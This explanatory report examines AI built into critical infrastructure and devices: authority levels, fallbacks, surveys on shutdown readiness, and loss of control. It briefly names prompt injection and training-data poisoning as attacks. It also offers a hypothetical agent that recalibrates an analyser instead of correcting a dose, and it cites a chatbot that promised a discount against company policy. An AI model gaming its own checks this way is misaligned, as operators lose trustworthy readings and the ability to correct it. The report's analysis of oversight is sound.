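# AI built into critical infrastructure and devices, and how well people can control it

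## What it means to embed AI in infrastructure and to control it

Embedded AI is a machine-learning model that works as a component of a larger system or device, running either on site or through a connection to its vendor. In critical infrastructure, that system may be a power grid, a waterworks, a telephone network, a railway, a hospital or a payment network. Some of these models produce forecasts for staff, some recommend settings, and some change the settings themselves. The worry is that an organisation's use of such a model may outgrow its staff's understanding of it, and that the organisation may learn how much it relied on the model only when the model fails.

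American law has defined critical infrastructure since 2001. The Critical Infrastructures Protection Act covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Because the definition depends on the consequences of failure, a payment network can qualify as readily as a dam. Which systems and assets qualify is still open to argument, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, lists defining and identifying critical infrastructure among its areas of enduring concern.

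Much of the equipment inside these systems is operational technology (OT), meaning programmable equipment that monitors or changes physical processes. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), counts industrial control systems, building automation, transport systems and devices that measure the physical environment as OT. Unlike an error in an office database, a wrong number in OT may have a physical effect, such as opening a valve, before anyone can correct it.

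Much OT runs on fixed rules written by engineers. The rule for a chlorine pump can be a single multiplication: pump rate = dose × flow. At a dose of 2 grams per cubic metre and a flow of 500 cubic metres an hour, the pump delivers 1,000 grams an hour. Anyone can check this by hand, and the same dose and flow will always give the same result.

A trained predictive model has no such line to check. Developers fit it to records of river temperature, cloudiness, flow and how much chlorine the water needed, and it can capture relationships too complex for anyone to write out as a rule. Its accuracy falls as real conditions move away from those records, which engineers call model drift.

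A large language model (LLM) is also a trained model. It takes a prompt in ordinary language and generates a response, usually with some deliberate randomness, so the same prompt can produce different responses. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, often an LLM, to choose and carry out actions as well as answer prompts. The term "agent" describes what the software may do and implies little about the mathematics inside it.

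### Where the AI sits

Engineers commonly describe the layout of an industrial site with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels, from the devices that touch the physical process up to the head office. The last column of the table below follows the 2025 joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies. The water works is an illustration.

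| Level | Equipment | At a water works | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Chlorine analyser, dosing pump | Source of training data for models at other levels |
| 1 | Local controllers | Controller that sets the pump's speed | Small pre-trained models, for example to flag abnormal readings |
| 2 | Local supervision: operators' screens and alarms | Display for one treatment line | Predictive models that warn early of equipment trouble |
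| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Record of every reading on the site | Predictive models for maintenance, and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Purchasing, billing, head office | LLMs and agents, for office workflow and analysis of exported data |

Predictive models typically belong to levels 0 to 3 and LLMs to levels 4 and 5. The list includes both established and potential uses, so it can't be used to count the systems in operation. A model's level also doesn't determine what it can control. A model on the business network can move a pump if someone has connected its output to the controller at level 1. A model inside that controller may only turn on a warning lamp.

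### How much authority it holds

An AI's reach depends on its authority to act. CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish passive AI, whose recommendations can go through a plant's existing change procedure, from active AI, which influences control directly. A finer scale has four grades: the AI advises, acts after approval, acts while a person watches, or acts alone. An AI that only advises is an advisory system. One that acts while a person watches, or acts alone, exercises closed-loop control, meaning it measures, decides and acts without waiting for approval.

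A hypothetical waterworks, with illustrative figures, adds chlorine to river water to kill microbes. The water then spends 30 minutes in a contact tank, passes an analyser that measures the remaining chlorine, and sits for four hours in a reservoir before it reaches the first homes. A trained model calculates the dose from river sensor readings. One night, slime coats the probe that measures organic matter. The model therefore treats the water as clean and sets the dose at 1 gram per cubic metre instead of the required 2.

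If the model only advises, its recommended dose of 1 appears on a screen while the pump keeps running at 2. The operator can catch the error by comparing the advice with a hand sample, and there is no deadline, because the dose stays the same until someone types in a new one. The weakness is that the model can also miss a needed change. If the river turns dirty but slime on the probe hides it, the model recommends no change, and no message prompts anyone to look.

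With approval, the software prepares the change and the operator presses a button to release it. If the request expires after ten minutes, the operator has that long to catch the same error, still before any under-dosed water is produced. But pressing "accept" takes almost no thought, less than typing a number, and after a few hundred sound requests it may become a habit. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

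When the model acts and the operator only watches, the operator learns of a change after it has happened. The pump drops to 1 immediately. A line on the display falls, but it also falls on nights when the river really is clean, so the first clear sign is the analyser's low reading half an hour later. By then the contact tank holds 250 cubic metres of under-dosed water. That water will reach a tap in four hours, and before then the operator has to notice the alarm, work out which instrument is right, set the pump to a fixed dose and deal with the water already on its way.

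A model that acts alone may be running a waterworks with no staff on site. If the fault begins at 1 a.m., the analyser reads low at 1.30 and the water reaches homes at 5.30. An automatic alarm that phones an on-call technician leaves them four hours, minus the drive, to respond. Without the alarm, the first person to notice could be the chemist who takes the morning sample at 8, two and a half hours after people began drinking the water. A more cautious design adds a trusted monitor, which switches the pump back to the old multiplication before the dose falls below, say, 1.5. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a proven controller takes over from an unproven one before the unproven one crosses a limit.

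The water takes four and a half hours to reach a tap, whatever the grade. The grade determines how much of that time a person can use, and whether anyone checks before the mistake or only after it. A power grid allows much less time. Its supply and demand can fall out of balance in seconds, so a person watching it may have no usable time at all.

### What effective control consists of

Effective control is the practical ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, change or stop it in time, and keep the service running afterwards. People can lack any one of these abilities while having the others.

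Seeing requires information that does not pass through the AI or share its faults. If the control-room display relied on the same slimed probe, the model's behaviour would look sensible to the operator. Judging requires knowledge, such as knowing that a dose of 1 is strange for this river after heavy rain. Intervening requires a command that reaches the pump soon enough and that the model does not overwrite five minutes later. Carrying on requires a fallback, meaning the people, simpler automation or spare equipment that take over when the AI fails or someone stops it.

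An off switch supplies only part of the third ability. Pressing it at the invented works stops the model, but somebody still has to know what dose the pump should give. Stopping the pump would send untreated water to the town. Closing the whole works would leave the town, including its hospital and fire hydrants, dependent on a reservoir that runs dry in four hours. Many machines have a safe state, a condition in which people can leave them without causing harm, but this works has one only while its reservoir lasts.

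Legal authority to overrule a model is also not enough to control it. A law, licence or contract can establish who may overrule the model and who answers for the result, but it doesn't provide the sensors or trained night staff needed to use that authority well. A manager who has full authority but doesn't know the right dose will reasonably leave the model on.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to count carrying on after the AI is off as part of control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. On this view, people need control over the outcome they want, here safe water, and the AI is one of the means. Much of the existing literature instead describes loss of control as a failure to constrain the AI itself. By that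 standard, a model that obeys every command is under control, even if nobody on the site knows what to command.

Chin and colleagues argue that an organisation must be able to set and re-set its goals to be in control. It also needs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, subsystems whose goals fit its own, and enough capacity to counter disturbances from its surroundings. They call this last requirement requisite variety, after the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. Seeing, judging and intervening closely match their loop, while carrying on depends mostly on capacity. Capacity includes time, since a thermostat that runs once a day will fail however powerful the heater is. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice, as when an owner caps a heater to save fuel. An off switch that nobody dares to press is another example of capacity that goes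 unused.

People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. One of the paper's cases is the payments company Klarna, which reported in 2024 that AI assistants handled two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna shrank its workforce, later admitted that it had gone too far, and began hiring again. It had given up some of its ability to deal with customers' problems, although no chatbot had taken power. Klarna had time to rehire because a customer with a billing question can usually wait, but a water works that has let its last manual operators go has four hours to replace them.

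Several organisations can lose control in this way at once. If forty plants run the same vendor's model and an update breaks it, all forty operators lose control of their dosing at the same time, and nobody else gains it. This is a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many systems because they share a component. Chin and colleagues see the conditions for it in the LLM market, where three companies accounted for 88% of business use through programming interfaces in 2025. That figure covers business customers in general, so it does not show how concentrated the supply of AI for infrastructure is.

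The definition is so broad that, taken literally, it counts a burnt-out pump as a loss of control. Chin and colleagues also let the meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context. They accept this breadth but ask anyone who describes a loss of control to say who lost it and at what level. I think that is a reasonable compromise for infrastructure, where the goal is often a number, such as a minimum level of chlorine at the tap.

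### Problems that need different remedies

Discussions of AI in infrastructure often conflate four problems: malfunction, attack through the AI, dependence, and an AI that acts against its operator's intent. The invented works can have each problem.

The slimed probe is a malfunction. The AI is mistaken, and better sensors, testing and monitoring will help. Model drift is also a malfunction, for instance if the works switches from river water to a borehole and the model keeps applying what it learned from the river.

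In an attack through the AI, someone deliberately causes it to make errors. An attacker might corrupt its training data, feed it false readings or, if it is an LLM, hide instructions in text it will process (prompt injection). The pump may behave just as it did with the slimed probe, but an attacker can choose the worst moment, interfere with the alarm as well, and try again after the repair.

Dependence is the degree to which the service fails or degrades without the AI, and it can be high even if the AI has no faults. The model may dose perfectly for six years while the staff forget how to do the job by hand, a loss that researchers call deskilling. If the vendor then goes bankrupt or the link to its servers goes down, the service suffers no matter how accurate the model was.

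An AI acts against its operator's intent when it pursues something other than what the operator wanted. Suppose the works tells an agent to keep the analyser's reading within limits, and the agent recalibrates the analyser instead of correcting the dose. Nobody attacked the agent, and it succeeded by its own measure. Chin and colleagues describe a human version, in which a delivery driver whose bonus depends on scanned parcels scans each barcode at the right address and keeps the parcel. Misalignment can be hard to distinguish from malfunction. They count an Air Canada chatbot as misaligned when it promised a passenger a discount against company policy, which many engineers would call a bug. The difference matters most when the operator tries to correct the system, because an agent with the wrong objective, unlike a slimed probe, may find another way to pursue it.

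AI-assisted cyberattacks are a separate subject, because the attacker uses AI as a tool and the target may be a facility with no AI in it. The electricity demand of data centres is also separate. A data centre can strain a grid because it is a very large customer, whether or not the grid's operators use AI.

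## Where AI runs in infrastructure, and how well its operators say they understand it

Power grid operators and banks mostly describe AI that advises their staff. AI also controls some equipment directly, such as batteries and data centre cooling, where its task is narrow and engineers can set hard limits on it. It is hard to tell how common each use is, because published accounts usually describe one deployment at a time. Utilities keep the details of their control systems private, partly because attackers could use those details, and vendors prefer to write about their successes. Public accounts therefore probably overstate how well the AI works and leave out much of what it is allowed to do.

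### Electricity

A grid operator has to keep supply and demand in balance at every moment, and much of that work starts with a forecast. A forecasting model uses weather predictions, the calendar and past demand to estimate the load for each hour of the next day. Staff and scheduling software then select which power stations to start. Open Climate Fix, a British non-profit, began a project with Britain's grid operator in 2021 to predict solar output a few hours ahead from satellite images of clouds. A model like this is an advisory system because it doesn't switch any equipment itself, but it still has a good deal of influence. An operator who expects a sunny afternoon will keep fewer gas plants ready. If clouds arrive in an hour, a plant that takes four hours to start can't replace the lost solar power in time.

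In fault detection, too, AI often advises staff. For example, a model learns how a transformer's temperature usually varies with its load. It flags readings that don't fit the pattern, and a crew then inspects the transformer. L.E.K. Consulting (2025) reported that 53% of utilities use AI for maintenance. That figure counts a utility running one trial the same as one using AI to monitor every substation, so it gives little idea of how much utilities depend on the models.

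Control-room assistants are newer. One of the more detailed field reports of 2026 comes from the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the grid for about 80% of California and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. Before a company takes a generator or a line out of service for repairs, CAISO's staff must check that the grid can cope without it. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that CAISO receives more than 500 new generator requests and 200 new transmission requests a day, with roughly 3,000 outages active at any time. Reviewing one day's outages takes about 40 hours of analysts' time across several teams.

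CAISO's tool, Genie, began as a pilot, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (July 2025). At that stage, its job was mostly to find documents. According to Latitude Media, it would point operators to the few relevant passages among hundreds of files of operating procedures, which its developers did not regard as prediction. Energy Central's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that testers were checking each agent separately for hallucinations, or invented answers. A full rollout by the end of 2025 depended on the tool cutting review times without making the reviews less reliable.

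By the time CAISO presented the work at an engineering conference in 2026, the tool was in production and had more functions. One agent reviews the next day's requests every night and writes a report that flags anomalies. Another answers questions about procedures and past outages, with citations, and a third monitors critical outages and sends alerts as conditions change. Khuhro also lists "autonomous agents", meaning that an event can trigger them without anyone asking, but they only analyse, monitor and advise. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and keep the final authority, so the whole tool is at the bottom of the scale of authority that runs from advising to acting alone.

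CAISO reported that Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. This isn't directly comparable with the 40 hours of human work, because reviewers still go through the requests in the morning. Khuhro is also a senior vice-president at OATI, the company that built Genie with CAISO. He reports the time saved but not the rate of missed conflicts, which reviewers would need to know how far to trust the nightly report. When an audience member asked how to test for missed events, the panel recommended comparing the AI with classical methods and keeping people in the loop as a second check. That check becomes weaker if busy reviewers start reading only the requests the software flags.

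CAISO is also testing time-series foundation models, which are large models pre-trained on many kinds of sequential data, to forecast how much spare capacity each part of its region will have. The work is at an early stage, and CAISO is comparing the results with those of older forecasting methods before it draws conclusions.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, presented a design at the same conference panel. Its researchers had found that language models have general knowledge of power systems but invent categories of data that don't exist, and sometimes reply in the wrong query language. In PNNL's design, an agent reads the state of the grid from a standardised data store and leaves the physics to a conventional power-flow solver, a program that calculates the flow on every line. The agent looks for overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits,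 identifies paths for moving power elsewhere, and checks what the generators can do. It then reruns the solver with its proposed remedy, so the operator can check the advice against a calculation that the language model didn't make. That calculation still depends on the data, and PNNL warned that stale data could lead to wrong answers and potentially to cascading failures.

A webinar agenda from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026), a research body that works with utilities, names applications for managing alarms, displaying weather and automating planning studies. At the conference, EPRI's Vikas Singhvi distinguished AI that automates reports and studies from AI that suggests actions to an operator, and thought that people who confuse the two are often disappointed. The distinction also matters for control, because an engineer can take a week to check a planning study, while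 a suggestion about a live alarm may be useful for only a minute. EPRI's plan for future control rooms keeps a person in the loop and preserves manual control.

*NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents eGridGPT, a similar assistant from NLR, the US energy laboratory formerly called NREL. It is a research system that combines language models with grid simulations to support operators' decisions. Its intended uses include sorting through floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. The laboratory's slides don't report its use in a working control room.

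*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes a language model assistant that answers questions about control logic at two gas-fired power plants. Control logic is the set of connections that determines, for example, which sensor can shut down a turbine. The assistant runs on site because the plants' policies restrict engineering data from leaving. The developers first used a vision language model, which reads images as well as text, to reconstruct the connections from 6,979 pages of PDF printouts. This took 3.1 hours on four high-end processors and had a precision of 0.51, meaning that about half of the connections it reported were real. An engineer who asked that version why a turbine had shut down might have received a fluent explanation based on a connection that did not exist.

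The developers then learned from the controls engineers that the software used to design the logic could export the connections directly. In the version they deployed, fixed software loads that export into a database and does all the searching. The LLM now only explains the evidence and, when the fixed software needs a fallback, helps classify the question. It no longer supplies the facts, though it can still explain a correct result badly.

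People have less time to make decisions about batteries, because a battery may need to switch from charging to discharging within seconds and its owner earns money by trading at prices that change every few minutes. Tesla sells a system called Autobidder that forecasts prices, bids in the electricity market and dispatches the battery. Tesla says the Hornsdale Power Reserve in South Australia has used it. This is closed-loop control, in which people set limits beforehand and the software acts within them. Companies can manage demand in the same way, for instance by delaying the charging of thousands of electric cars. If a vendor's whole fleet of batteries made the same timing mistake, it would be a common-mode failure, whereas a mistake by one battery would hardly affect the grid.

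Language models have had a less direct role in controlling batteries. *Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring for Battery Energy Storage System* (2026) describes a tool that turns an operator's question into a database query. Software checks that the query can only read data and limits it to a set of prepared views, so a misunderstood question may give the operator a wrong answer but cannot make the batteries charge or discharge. The developers tested the tool on a simulated local power line with batteries, using it to find voltages outside their limits and to check whether the power delivered had followed its target.

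### Water, telecoms, transport and cloud computing

DC Water, the utility that serves Washington, D.C., introduced a tool called Pipe Sleuth in the late 2010s. It scans video from inside sewers and marks defects for staff to assess. A cracked sewer can usually wait while an inspector watches the footage again. A model that sets a chlorine dose would need much closer supervision, though both would count as "AI in water" in a survey.

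Telecoms companies have announced systems with more authority than a sewer inspection tool. In March 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud presented RAN Guardian, an agent for the radio network that connects phones to masts. They said it would detect problems and correct them. But an announcement is weak evidence of how well people can control a system. To judge that, an outsider would need to know which settings the agent may change, on how many masts, and which changes need an engineer's approval.

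City traffic departments have used AI in an advisory role. Google's Green Light analyzes driving patterns and recommends new timings for traffic lights, and city engineers decide whether to adopt them. Google reported in October 2023 that the system was running at 70 junctions in 12 cities. The lights still run on a fixed timing plan, so they would keep working if Google withdrew the service, but their timings would slowly go out of date.

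In 2016, a model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and staff put them into effect. In 2018, Google announced that the model was setting the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it took in readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible settings would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient ones that met its safety constraints. The local control system checked each instruction against its own limits, and operators could switch from AI control back to the ordinary rules at any time. Google said it made the change partly because carrying out the recommendations took operators too much effort. Other organisations may give their advisory systems direct control for the same reason.

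AI also writes some of the software that infrastructure runs on. Google stated in April 2026 that AI writes 75% of its new code. This code is ordinary software that follows fixed instructions when it runs, so it does not count as embedded AI, and engineers can in principle read and test every line. Control becomes a problem when a service fails and someone has to repair code that no person on the team wrote. How carefully engineers reviewed the code beforehand then matters a great deal. The 75% figure covers only new code, and it does not show how much of the code already running came from AI, or how much of the new code ends up in services that hospitals, banks or utilities rely on.

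### Adoption as utility executives report it

National Grid Partners, the venture capital arm of the energy company National Grid, published a survey of utility innovation in October 2025. *Utilities get the message about innovation and AI shows survey* (Largue, 2025) reported that 96% of the 166 industry leaders surveyed called AI a strategic focus, though an executive can say this without having installed any. National Grid Partners also invests in start-ups and announced an investment in an AI fund along with the results, so it has some interest in enthusiastic answers. The less flattering finding that 66% of respondents considered a shortage of talent the top obstacle to deploying AI may be more informative (National Grid Partners, 2025). A utility that can't find enough people to install a model may also struggle to find people who can judge its advice.

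Accounts of the survey disagree about what another figure, 42%, measures. AllMind's *Empowering the Grid* describes it as the share of companies still exploring AI or in early implementation, while Utility Dive's *Utilities see AI as tool for grid modernization but lack expertise* describes it as the share planning targeted deployments over the next two years. A company could fit both descriptions, and under either one the figure is not a count of working systems.

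S&P Global found much higher use. Among its respondents from energy and utility companies, 27% said their organisation had integrated agentic AI throughout, and a further 33% said it had done so in particular departments or projects. The shares across all industries were 18% and 27%. These answers are hard to reconcile with the field reports, in which a large grid operator needed months of testing to bring a single outage tool into production. Respondents probably counted office assistants, and perhaps older automation that vendors now sell as "agentic". The question covered the whole organisation, so a utility with agents in billing and none in the control room could truthfully answer yes.

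### What financial firms let AI do

In card payments, a model's advice can become a decision without anyone changing the model. Visa reported in 2019 that its Advanced Authorization system scored the fraud risk of a payment in about a millisecond. Visa passes the score to the bank that issued the card, and the bank decides whether to approve the payment. The score is formally advice, but the bank's software applies the bank's rules to it and no employee reads it while the customer waits, so the combined system is closed-loop.

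Britain has unusually detailed figures on finance, because the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate the sector, survey firms about AI every two years or so. They published the fourth edition on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, and 105 firms answered the full set of questions. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the shares of those 105 firms that had deployed agents with each kind of authority:

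| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement in real time | 2% |

A firm can appear in more than one row. The 2% amounts to about two firms. The 46% is at least as interesting, because an agent that acts within predefined rules may do so without waiting for anyone's approval, and safety then depends on the rules. Firms were cautious about where they let agents act. No more than 9% had agents, or planned to have them within a year, for executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

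In the 2024 edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which covered 118 firms, 2% of all AI *use cases* made decisions fully autonomously. The 2% for 2026 is a share of *firms*, and a firm with hundreds of AI systems needs only one broadly autonomous agent to be counted, so the two figures can't show that autonomy has stayed level. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also warns against simply comparing the overall adoption rates, 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed.

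Estimates of AI adoption can depend more on which firms are surveyed than on two years of growth. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, compared with about 75% in the regulators' sample. Part of the gap comes from firm size, since larger firms across the economy had adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. The regulators' figures are best read as describing the banks, insurers and investment firms that replied.

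### What financial firms say they understand

In 2024 the regulators asked firms how well they understood the AI technologies in their operations, whether built in-house or bought. Among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% reported "partial understanding" and 34% "complete understanding". The Bank of England attributed the lack of complete understanding largely to third-party models, which firms understood less well than their own.

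The firms rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it by asking them to explain a model's output or predict how changing an input would affect it. The person who fills in a survey may know more or less about the model than the staff who work with it. "Complete understanding" could mean that a firm's specialists can trace a calculation, or only that the firm has the right documents on file. Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some method of explaining it. A popular one, Shapley values, estimates how much each input contributed to a particular prediction. A bank can use them to see that a customer's income weighed heavily in a refused loan, but they don't show whether the model will still be right after a recession changes what income predicts.

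Operators could more easily defend a claim to understand their AI completely in 2024 than they can now. In 2024, the most common type was gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, at 32% of use cases. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs, made up 17%. In 2026, generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems. The categories differ somewhat, but the shift toward generative AI is clear enough. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants from regulated firms said that the traditional way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, was not tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex AI. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

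Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had developed internally, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. Because these figures describe what firms rely on for assurance, they do not continue the 2024 series on partial and complete understanding, but they do suggest that firms understand third-party systems less well. Legal 500 reports that 81% of firms relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for the third-party systems they rated highly material, meaning those with the greatest impact on the business.

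Third parties also supply a growing share of important systems. According to DIGIT, they supplied 53% of highly material systems in 2026, up from 35% two years earlier. A contract with a supplier may compensate a bank for a failure, but it won't help the bank's staff recognise one. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported, and Lewis Silkin puts the share at 54% for the three largest suppliers of models through programming interfaces.

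A firm's knowledge of a model it has bought can also go out of date. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concern that vendors introduce changes, often at short notice, over which firms have limited control. A bank may therefore be running a different version from the one it tested. Ongoing monitoring would catch some of the resulting errors, but only around half of the firms in the 2026 survey reported doing it, while 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards.

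Leaving a supplier is harder still. Many firms described their cloud relationships as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans. Some roundtable participants told the Bank of England (2026) that switching AI providers may become harder as firms build models into agents throughout their core business.

Firms also need to know which AI systems they have before they can understand or stop them. The regulators' counts depend on each firm's own list of its systems. In 2024 the median was nine use cases across all firms, 39 at large UK banks and 49 at large international ones. Firms also named embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most over three years. A model that arrived in an update to a payroll package may be missing from a firm's list, and so would not be counted in the survey. Lewis Silkin advises firms to map where they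 use AI and which third parties that AI depends on.

In October 2026 the FCA reported that some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise a problem or challenge a decision, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

### Whether anyone could stop it quickly

ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit, security and governance workers, asked more than 3,400 of them how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. In results released in March 2026, 56% did not know, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. European respondents gave similar answers. Of 681 surveyed, 59% did not know and 21% said half an hour or less (SecurityBrief UK, *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds*, 2026).

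The poll covered organisations of all kinds, so its results are not specific to power companies or waterworks. An auditor who didn't know the answer may have an engineer colleague who does. ISACA also sells training and credentials in AI governance, which gives it a reason to publicise gaps. Still, security staff are among the people an organisation would call in an incident, and not knowing the answer would delay their response.

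The confident answers are also open to doubt. Only 12% of respondents told ISACA that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. Since 32% said they could stop a system within an hour, at least 20% of respondents gave that answer without reporting a documented, regularly tested process. A further 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process, according to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*.

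The same poll asked how people oversee what AI does. 36% of respondents said that humans approve most AI-generated actions before they happen, 26% said that humans review selected decisions afterwards, 11% said that people intervene only after an alert, and 20% did not know. These answers differ from accounts in electricity and finance, where operators stress that a person has the final say. The difference may come from the mix of organisations polled and from the many trivial actions, such as sorting email, that few people would want to approve one by one.

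Stopping the AI within an hour would be soon enough at the waterworks with the four-hour reservoir, but far too late on a power grid. Operators also need a way to carry on without it, and in ISACA's account of the poll, Tamim Ahmed listed fallback options among the things a real incident requires. For example, a bank that switches off its fraud model still has to decide whether to let payments through unscreened or decline them all.

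## AI built into devices, controllers and chips

Someone who buys a pump controller, a hospital scanner or a laptop may get a trained model as one component among hundreds, without asking for it or knowing it is there. The buyer usually can't inspect the model or find out what data the maker trained it on, and may need the maker's help to correct it or turn it off.

According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the joint guidance behind the table of levels above, some OT devices already have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. One example is a model that predicts changes in a power grid's frequency. The agencies expect vendors to also sell devices whose AI helps engineer and modify the control itself.

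An owner knows more about a model that the site's own engineers installed than about one the vendor installed. Beckhoff, a German maker of industrial controllers, sells software that runs a neural network inside the controller's real-time cycle. An engineer trains the network elsewhere and loads it as a file, so the plant can keep a copy and record which version is running. If the vendor installed the model, the owner depends on the vendor's documents. CISA and its partners advise owners to ask for a software bill of materials (a list of the software components in a product) and to find out where the vendor hosts any models. They also advise that the contract give the operator the right to disable AI features.

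### Medical devices, cars and computers

Medicine has one of the better public records of AI inside products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, keeps a list of those that contain AI. The update of 4 September 2026 had 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,230 in radiology, 154 in cardiology and none that uses generative AI. About 96% reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route usually requires no new clinical trial.

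A hospital can't use the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* to establish that a scanner has no AI in it. Mesko recalls that approvals originally didn't state whether a device used AI, so his institute went through them and built its own database before the FDA published one. The FDA still relies partly on what makers disclose. It encourages them to mention AI in their public summaries, and it leaves devices whose summaries aren't yet public for a later update.

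The model in a device may also change after the hospital buys it. A maker normally needs new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a predetermined change control plan, which the maker submits for authorisation along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely effects, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without seeking new authorisation.

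To take an invented example, a maker might get permission in advance to retrain a lung-scan model on images from a new brand of scanner, provided the model still finds at least 92% of tumours in a fixed test set. A person can review each change before release, or software can make the changes automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning.

According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the maker's plan should state whether an update is automatic, what users have to do, when it will happen and what share of installed devices will receive it. Two hospitals with the same product may therefore run different versions for a time. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that the guidance covers criteria for going back to an earlier version, and labels disclosing that the device contains machine learning. These are recommendations, but the law lets the FDA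 require a maker to notify users if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. The plan lets the FDA examine the method for changing a device before the change is made. The hospital gets a notice, but still has to work out whether its patients resemble those in the maker's test.

Car makers can also change a driver-assistance system after the sale, though the effect may depend on owners' choices. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over its Autopilot system and sent the remedy as a software download. In April 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

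Phones and office computers now also carry language models. Apple announced in 2024 that a model with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) would run on its newer phones. Microsoft supplies a small model called Phi Silica with some Windows PCs and updates it through Windows Update. A water company that has never approved an AI project may therefore have language models on many of its laptops. This matters little if staff only use the models to summarise emails, but it matters more if an engineer programs controllers on one of those laptops.

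### Three places to keep a model

Who can correct or stop a built-in model depends largely on where its weights are stored. Weights are the parameters that determine how a model responds to an input.

| Where the weights are | Who can correct them | Who can stop the model | What happens offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cloud, on the vendor's servers | The vendor, for all customers at once | The vendor, or an owner who disconnects the device | The AI function stops, and the device needs a fallback |
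| In the device's updatable memory | The vendor, or the owner if the device accepts the owner's files | The owner, if there is a setting for it, and the vendor while the device is connected | The last installed version keeps running |
| Fixed in silicon | Nobody, short of replacing the chip | Whoever controls the device's power or settings | The model keeps running unchanged |

When a device relies on a model in the cloud, the vendor can correct an error for every customer within hours, but customers lose the function if the connection fails. Even a vehicle with its own computer may depend on remote staff, and robotaxis have stopped in traffic while waiting for them to answer.

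A device that stores its AI model in updatable memory can keep working during a network failure, and its owner can test a new version of the model before installing it. But many devices accept only files that carry the maker's digital signature. If the maker goes out of business, the owner may have a working model that nobody can legitimately correct.

Until 2026, building a whole language model into a chip was mostly an idea. That February, the start-up Taalas announced the HC1, a chip with the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B hardwired into its circuits. An ordinary AI chip uses much of its time and power fetching weights from memory. The HC1 needs neither the expensive high-bandwidth memory nor the liquid cooling of such chips, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. It generates close to 17,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per second. According to CNX Software's *Taalas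 HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026), it is about ten times as fast as a chip from Cerebras, a specialist in fast AI hardware, uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build.

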